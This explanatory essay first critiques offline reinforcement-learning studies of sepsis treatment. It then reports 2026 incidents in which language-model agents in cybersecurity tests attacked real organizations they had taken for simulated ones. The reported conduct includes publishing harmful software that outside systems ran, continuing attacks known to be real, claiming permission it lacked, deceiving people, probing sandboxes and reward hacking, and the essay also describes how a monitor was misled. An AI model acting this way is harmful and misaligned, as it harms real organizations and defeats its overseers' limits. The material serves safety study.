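Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the five researchers who developed the AI Clinician, also worked on this critique. In the original study, they avoided weights of zero by assuming that the agent follows its recommendation 99% of the time and takes some other action 1% of the time. This gives every patient some weight but hardly changes which patients affect the result. If the 1% is spread evenly over the 24 other actions, one disagreement still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400.

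Importance weighting can also favor a dangerous policy. Gottesman and colleagues found that, by one weighted estimate, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to beat every other policy, including the doctors'. The only patients who match that policy are those who never needed either treatment, and they usually survive. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) notes that several sepsis studies have found the same result with the methods researchers use to justify learned policies.

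Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, made it one of their main objections that the AI Clinician could owe its score to untreated patients. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this cannot be the case, since the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. Their reply is a fair answer to that objection, but they concede that the method can rank a policy highly because of which patients' treatment happens to match it. The patients who match the AI Clinician could be unusual in some other way.

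The reply also points out that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This shows that most individual recommendations were not very unusual, but it does little to support the evaluation, which needs stays where doctors followed the whole sequence of recommendations. If doctors choose each recommended action 5% of the time, they follow three recommendations in a row in one stay out of 8,000.

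Komorowski and colleagues had a stronger argument against Jeter and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the study. The attempt used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so it could not test decisions about whether to start treatment.

### What the doctors could see

Collecting more patients would solve the problem of few matches, but it would not help with confounding, where doctors act on something missing from the record, like the unrecorded ice on the canal path. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the record, but doctors at the bedside can see that 200 of them are much sicker. The doctors give 10% of the milder patients and 80% of the sicker ones a drug that has no effect on anyone.

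| | Milder | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Patients who did not get the drug | 720 | 40 | 760 |
| Deaths among those patients | 72 (10%) | 20 (50%) | 92 (12%) |

The drug does not change the overall death rate of 18%, yet withholding it appears to lower the rate to 12%. Importance weighting would correct this if the record included severity. Each severe patient who went without the drug would count five times and each milder one about 1.1 times, raising the estimate to 18%. Because the record omits severity, every untreated patient gets the same weight, and the estimate stays at 12%.

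*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, published in 2019 by a group that included Gottesman and members of the AI Clinician team, warns that the error is harder to remove when treatment consists of many decisions. For example, a severe infection that the record describes poorly can affect today's dose, tomorrow's blood pressure and the dose after that.

Confounding also undermines the finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendation. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual doses and got the same U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths where the two agreed. They then did the same for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody. Both curves were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors all three were indistinguishable. Most recommended doses were far smaller than the largest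 doses doctors gave, so a large difference from the recommendation usually meant a large actual dose, which doctors give to the sickest patients.

Missing measurements can mislead an agent in a similar way, because doctors order more tests when they are worried. Komorowski and colleagues filled gaps by carrying the last value forward for a limited time and then, in the Boston data, by borrowing values from similar patients. Suppose a patient's blood test is normal at eight o'clock, the patient visibly worsens at ten, and the doctor raises the dose before ordering another test. If the normal result is carried forward, the record shows a patient with normal results getting a high dose and then deteriorating, so the dose looks harmful. The record can also include information that doctors didn't yet have. The database files some laboratory results under the time the blood was drawn, so the agent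 could use results that the doctors were still waiting for.

Excluding patients for a sensible reason can still distort the data. Komorowski and colleagues removed patients whose doctors had apparently stopped trying to save them. They identified these patients partly by whether they died soon after vasopressors were stopped. Patients who survived after stopping vasopressors stayed in the data, which could make stopping look safer than it is.

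### Different choices, different treatments

A policy that reflected real medical knowledge should not change much when researchers vary an arbitrary choice. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and learned a policy, then repeated this four times with a different random start for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. Choosing at random among 25 treatments would give about 4% agreement.

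The available actions also affected what agents recommended. An agent that could decide only whether to put a patient on a breathing tube recommended it noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognize patients who needed more help, but a breathing tube was the only treatment it could recommend. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared. Other policies recommended minimal treatment for the very sickest patients. Almost all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, while the records contained almost no examples of minimal treatment that could count against it. The same extrapolation error made robots favor untried movements.

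The AI Clinician's advantage also depended on how its designers modeled the doctors. When they kept the agent's policy fixed and estimated the doctors' behavior in 500 different ways, the agent's lower confidence limit exceeded the doctors' upper limit in 66.4% of cases. Their test of the chosen policy on separate hospitals guards against a lucky choice among the 500 versions but not against confounding, because doctors everywhere give higher doses to sicker patients.

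In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that needed prospective testing before clinical use.

### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

Later researchers have asked narrower questions. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, published in JAMA, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied patients who were already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. Each hour, their agent decided only whether to add a second drug, vasopressin. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a substance in the blood that rises in severe illness. These changes gave the agent feedback long before the patient left the hospital.

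The researchers learned a rule for when to start vasopressin from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients at 227 others. Under the rule, 87% of the patients in the test group would have received vasopressin, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. Patients would also have started vasopressin while on a lower dose of norepinephrine, at a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute rather than 0.37. When doctors' decisions matched the rule, the odds of death were 19% lower, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

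This study is better than the AI Clinician study in several respects. It considers one yes-or-no decision, which leaves much less room for disagreement than the AI Clinician's 25 combinations of doses. The researchers also tried hard to find flaws in their own result, and some of those attempts succeeded.

| Version of the analysis | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Main result | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) |
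| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79–1.11) |
| Pennsylvania hospitals, adjusting for hospital and unit | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | Not statistically significant |
| Equal weight for each part of the reward | Not statistically significant |

An odds ratio below 1 favors the rule, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no benefit. There is no medical reason to divide a patient's record into one-hour rather than two-hour steps, so it is troubling that the result depends on this choice.

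The doctors' treatment also matched the rule's recommendations less often than the size of the study suggests. For at least 56% of the patients, the rule recommended a drug that the doctors never gave. Among 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and the doctors gave it, only 14% received it in the hour that the rule recommended.

Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that, to explain the whole result, an unrecorded factor would have to make treatment in line with the rule 1.46 times as likely and also change the risk of death by a factor of 1.46. Applying the same formula to the weaker end of the interval, 0.91, gives about 1.27, which would be enough to make the main result statistically insignificant. The record did not include where the infection was or how quickly doctors controlled its source, for example by draining an abscess. A hospital that does this quickly might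 well also start vasopressin early, so an unrecorded factor that strong is easy to imagine.

*ABC'S of AI*, a guide to AI studies for doctors, compares the learned rule with randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. It cites a combined relative risk of death of 0.95 from the trials, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, and advises caution because the learned rule appears to do better. However, the rule's figure of 0.81 is an odds ratio. If 40% of patients die, that is roughly a relative risk of 0.88, which is just inside the trials' range. The trials also did not test the rule's timing, so they neither confirm nor contradict its apparent benefit.

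### When doctors receive the advice

A treatment program would probably advise doctors instead of replacing them, so researchers need to measure how its advice affects doctors' decisions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used patient scenarios to study how the AI Clinician's suggestions affect prescriptions, but following those suggestions helps only if they are good.

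In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a program simpler than a reinforcement learning agent. It finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records, groups them by the treatment given, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. On the records of 6,928 patients, the program scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors, as estimated by weighted importance sampling. This advantage disappeared in complex cases. For example, where the plausible treatments differed widely, the program scored 1.43 points lower than the doctors, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

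The small number of patients per treatment may explain part of this. If 100 similar cases were spread evenly over 12 treatments, each treatment would have about eight. Even if every treatment had a true death rate of 20%, there would be an 89% chance that at least one showed no deaths, and the program would recommend it. A high overall score can also come mostly from easy cases, where doctors already know what to do.

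The researchers then gave six complex written cases to 228 critical-care physicians. Five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Without advice, the physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time. Those who saw the program's single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, although always following it would have led to a top-rated treatment only 31.8% of the time. When the recommendation was poor, they often reconsidered and chose a similar but better treatment. The improvement over physicians without advice was not statistically significant, and the experiment measured expert ratings rather than patient outcomes. The experiment shows that a program's score on old records can greatly overstate or understate the quality of the decisions doctors make with it.

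### Evidence from trials

Old records can show that treatment matching a learned policy is associated with good outcomes. They can also show that doctors treat similar patients very differently, which suggests where a trial would be useful, and help researchers choose what to test. Gottesman and colleagues recommend keeping to treatments that doctors already use and looking for small changes.

Better outcomes among patients whose treatment matched the policy can't establish that following the policy caused those outcomes. Their treatment may have matched because they were less sick, because their illness was typical and easy to treat, or because they were in a better hospital. As with the unrecorded ice, a pessimistic algorithm doesn't remove this problem.

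The published claims for both the AI Clinician and the vasopressin rule are based only on hospital records. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use requires randomized trials. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah says the vasopressin study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the researchers plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings.

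*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes VASSPR, a randomized trial that assigns hospitals to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The higher threshold is close to the median dose at which doctors started vasopressin in the JAMA study, and the lower one leads to an earlier start than the learned rule. Because the trial does not use the learned rule, it can show whether starting earlier helps on average, but not whether an agent times the drug better for each patient than a fixed threshold does.

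A trial of the rule would be large but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%, about what the JAMA result implies, researchers would need roughly 1,500 patients in each group. The trial would count every patient in their randomly assigned group, so unlike importance weighting, it would not lose patients as the number of decisions grew. Random assignment would also balance the groups, on average, on everything that doctors can see but the record omits. Doctors would sometimes overrule the program, so the trial would measure the effect of offering its advice, which is what a hospital would need to know before installing the program.

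## Incident reports from 2026 of agents that misjudged their surroundings

The sim-to-real gap arises because a simulator differs from the world. An agent can also fail when the two look alike and it mistakes a real system for part of a simulation. In 2026, language-model agents attacked real organizations' computers during safety tests, and some wrote that everything around them was simulated.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began looking for similar cases after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated July 30, covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents involving six runs and three organizations.

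In each run, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm had left the connection open. Anthropic also hadn't told the models which systems they were allowed to attack.

### How the models reacted to signs of reality

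Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for the fictional company when it found a real one with nearly the same name. In all four of its runs, it eventually wrote that the system was real but continued the attack. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 considered publishing harmful software on a public site from which programmers install code. It wrote that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", but then argued that the internet around it was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The date was correct, but a model's training text ends before anyone uses the model, so the true date can look like one from the future. Mythos 5 published the software, and 15 outside systems ran it. The model took their responses for scripted behavior in the exercise.

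An internal research model, the newest of the three, also treated real systems as simulated for most of its run. It then noticed that a system it had broken into was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the system was real, and stopped.

Anthropic noted that this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Its later tests support the warning. When it replayed the research model's run from the point where the model recognized a real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time, but if it tended to repeat the same decision, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

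### Testing the explanation

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty setup, though it also said that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally would have. It revised this account in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which adds a fourth incident that the first search had missed. That incident took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as severe.

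Anthropic now thinks that the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing, and that they were reckless about possible harm. It also concedes that it should not have relied only on what the models wrote to make strong claims about what they believed.

To avoid relying only on what the models wrote, the researchers took the record of a run, changed one thing in it, and let the model continue from there. When they added evidence that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as before. Telling it bluntly that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish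 instead.

A mistaken belief therefore explains only part of what Mythos 5 did, since its actions hardly changed when its stated belief did. It also didn't need to know whether its target was real to stop. At one point the researchers asked it for the probability that the target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 2% or less. Suppose solving the exercise earns 1 point and harming a real organization loses 100. At 5%, continuing earns 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 points on average, and it is worth doing only if the probability is below about 1%. The penalty for an irreversible mistake could be much higher.

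Opus 4.7 made a different error. It usually said that the company was real, and extra evidence of this did not change its actions. It acted against the company in about 69% of replays, which fell to 23% when a notice said that access was not permitted, and to zero with a forceful instruction. When the researchers asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had given it permission, it always admitted that it had none.

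These incidents happened partly because the models were in exercises they could neither finish nor leave. The research model's original target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. When the researchers replayed that moment with a way to end an impossible task without penalty, the model used it every time. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times during the real run, but a fault in the test program stopped it from quitting.

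The replays have limits. Most began from a record in which the model was already pursuing the wrong course, and language models graded the results. In longer replays, another Claude model also made up the outside systems' responses. Anthropic seems right to have more confidence in differences between versions of the same replay than in the absolute percentages.

Anthropic is also investigating its own products. Its September account is more critical of the models than its July account. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis, but outsiders have not seen most of the evidence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes an agreement for METR to investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees.

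METR does not appear to have published that investigation by late November 2026. It has published other work on Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. METR's November study of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research is also separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

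### Whether training in simulations caused the mistake

Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suggests that this may bias its models toward assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. Neither account shows that this hypothesis is true.

Training mostly on mock websites could produce such a bias. Suppose an agent has practised on 999 mock websites for every real one, and then sees evidence that is 100 times as likely on a real site as on a mock one. If it weighs the evidence correctly but assumes real sites are as rare as they were in training, it will put the chance that the site is real at only about 9%. An agent trained only on mock sites would need even stronger evidence.

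Anthropic found related behavior in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, in which the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or program was simulated. The website or program was in fact simulated, and in some of these tasks the intended solution was unavailable. However, the behavior fell during training from about 0.65% to 0.14% of episodes in the kinds of task where it occurred. If training had consistently rewarded the excuse, one would expect the behavior to become more common. Anthropic found no definite root cause.

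Another result suggests that a fixed bias from training can't be the full explanation. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described only about 1% of the evidence as coming from real systems. The copies had the same training, so the difference must come from the rest of Mythos 5's context during the incident, which included the task, the false statement about internet access and its own earlier reasoning. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these three.

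In a further test, a reminder of which systems it could touch stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This suggests that the model's own recent activity weakened the reminder's effect.

To test the hypothesis directly, researchers could copy a model midway through training and give every copy the same kinds of task, with the same rewards and the same number of impossible tasks. The copies would differ only in the share of tasks that use real systems owned by the researchers. The researchers would then give all the copies new exercises, some real and some simulated, and count how often each copy mistook one for the other. If training in simulations causes the error, copies trained only on simulated systems should mistake real ones for simulations most often. The researchers would have to count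 harmful actions separately, because Mythos 5's beliefs and actions did not change together.

In its closest experiment, Anthropic instead tested a remedy. It took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with more tasks that teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the midway version both were trained from.

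The result is good evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning, but it doesn't identify what caused it. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because employees found the model more usable without them, and it now calls that decision a mistake. The released model's training had also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions, which might discourage a model from asking whether a target is in scope, so the extra tasks may not account for all of the difference.

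### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published its own case in August 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test and were aimed at real people and organizations. Some were attempts to deceive people. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

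Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5, which took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two came from one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this kind of behavior doesn't seem to require a false statement like Anthropic's. But AISI's instructions were also faulty, and in some runs they led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. OpenAI adds that AISI had named the networks the agents could attack but had not told them how they could use the internet. The faulty instructions can't explain all of the misbehavior, because in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI was not certain when the agents understood that they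 were acting in the real world.

Mythos 5 had incidents in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the margin of error would extend from about 11% to 35%. But some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent and the real uncertainty is greater. The five models with no recorded incidents averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in 10% of runs would have a 39% chance of having no incidents in nine runs.

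Even a precise figure would apply only to this challenge, with the internet open and the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. The rate also depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, while AISI's count is about one in 12. Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model could have reached the internet, however unlikely it was to meet a real system or an impossible task. Neither figure estimates how often a released model would do something similar in ordinary work. The reports do show that capable models can act against real people and organizations for hours without anyone asking them to, and that pre-release testing failed to predict it.

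### Changes to tests and training

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and resumed them under rules described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Under these rules, testers should verify that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution, and list what the model may attack. They should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." If someone has left the connection open, the instruction still applies, whereas the description is false and gives the model a reason to doubt what it sees. AISI is adding tighter network controls, monitoring during runs, and checks that each task has a proper solution.

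The replays suggest that clear instructions help but that their effect can fade, as it did with the reminder to Mythos 5. Anthropic has therefore also built a monitor that can block an action before it happens and end the run. The company reports that the monitor reliably catches the behavior in these incidents.

An older monitor, which reads records afterwards, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. This monitor is itself a Claude model, and Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to judge that the environment was simulated. When the researchers showed it only the actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

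Anthropic is repairing or removing training tasks that reward cheating and adding tasks that reward stopping. Some of this work predates the reports. During a month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments as faulty. It suspects that reward hacking learned in training generalized to the behavior in the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 flawed environments, and that model attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. Mythos 5 never did so in the same simulation. The experiment therefore shows that reward hacking can lead to such attacks, but not that it caused the Mythos 5 incident.

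Anthropic also tested eight models in two simulations based on the incidents. One was a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. The other was a set of tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it runs. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
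|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. In the hacking exercise, however, they did worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so most of the apparent progress there comes from comparing them with Mythos 5, which did unusually badly. The sandbox results are better evidence of a lasting improvement. Neither test isolates the effect of the changes to training, since the models differ in many other ways.

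A model that recognizes a test can behave worse or better than it would in real use. Whenever a model did something severely harmful in the hacking exercise, it had correctly written that the situation was at least partly fake. Such a model might be more careful with a real company. A model that realizes researchers are watching for misconduct might behave better than it would elsewhere. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

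The most encouraging figures come from Siren, a test that Anthropic released in November. It gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where forbidden resources would help them finish. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused such resources in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models in 0.6% to 1.6%. Stating the rules explicitly also reduced attempts to get around them. The test is closer to everyday work than a hacking exercise is, but Anthropic built the scenarios to tempt the models, so the rates don't estimate how often they would misbehave in normal use.
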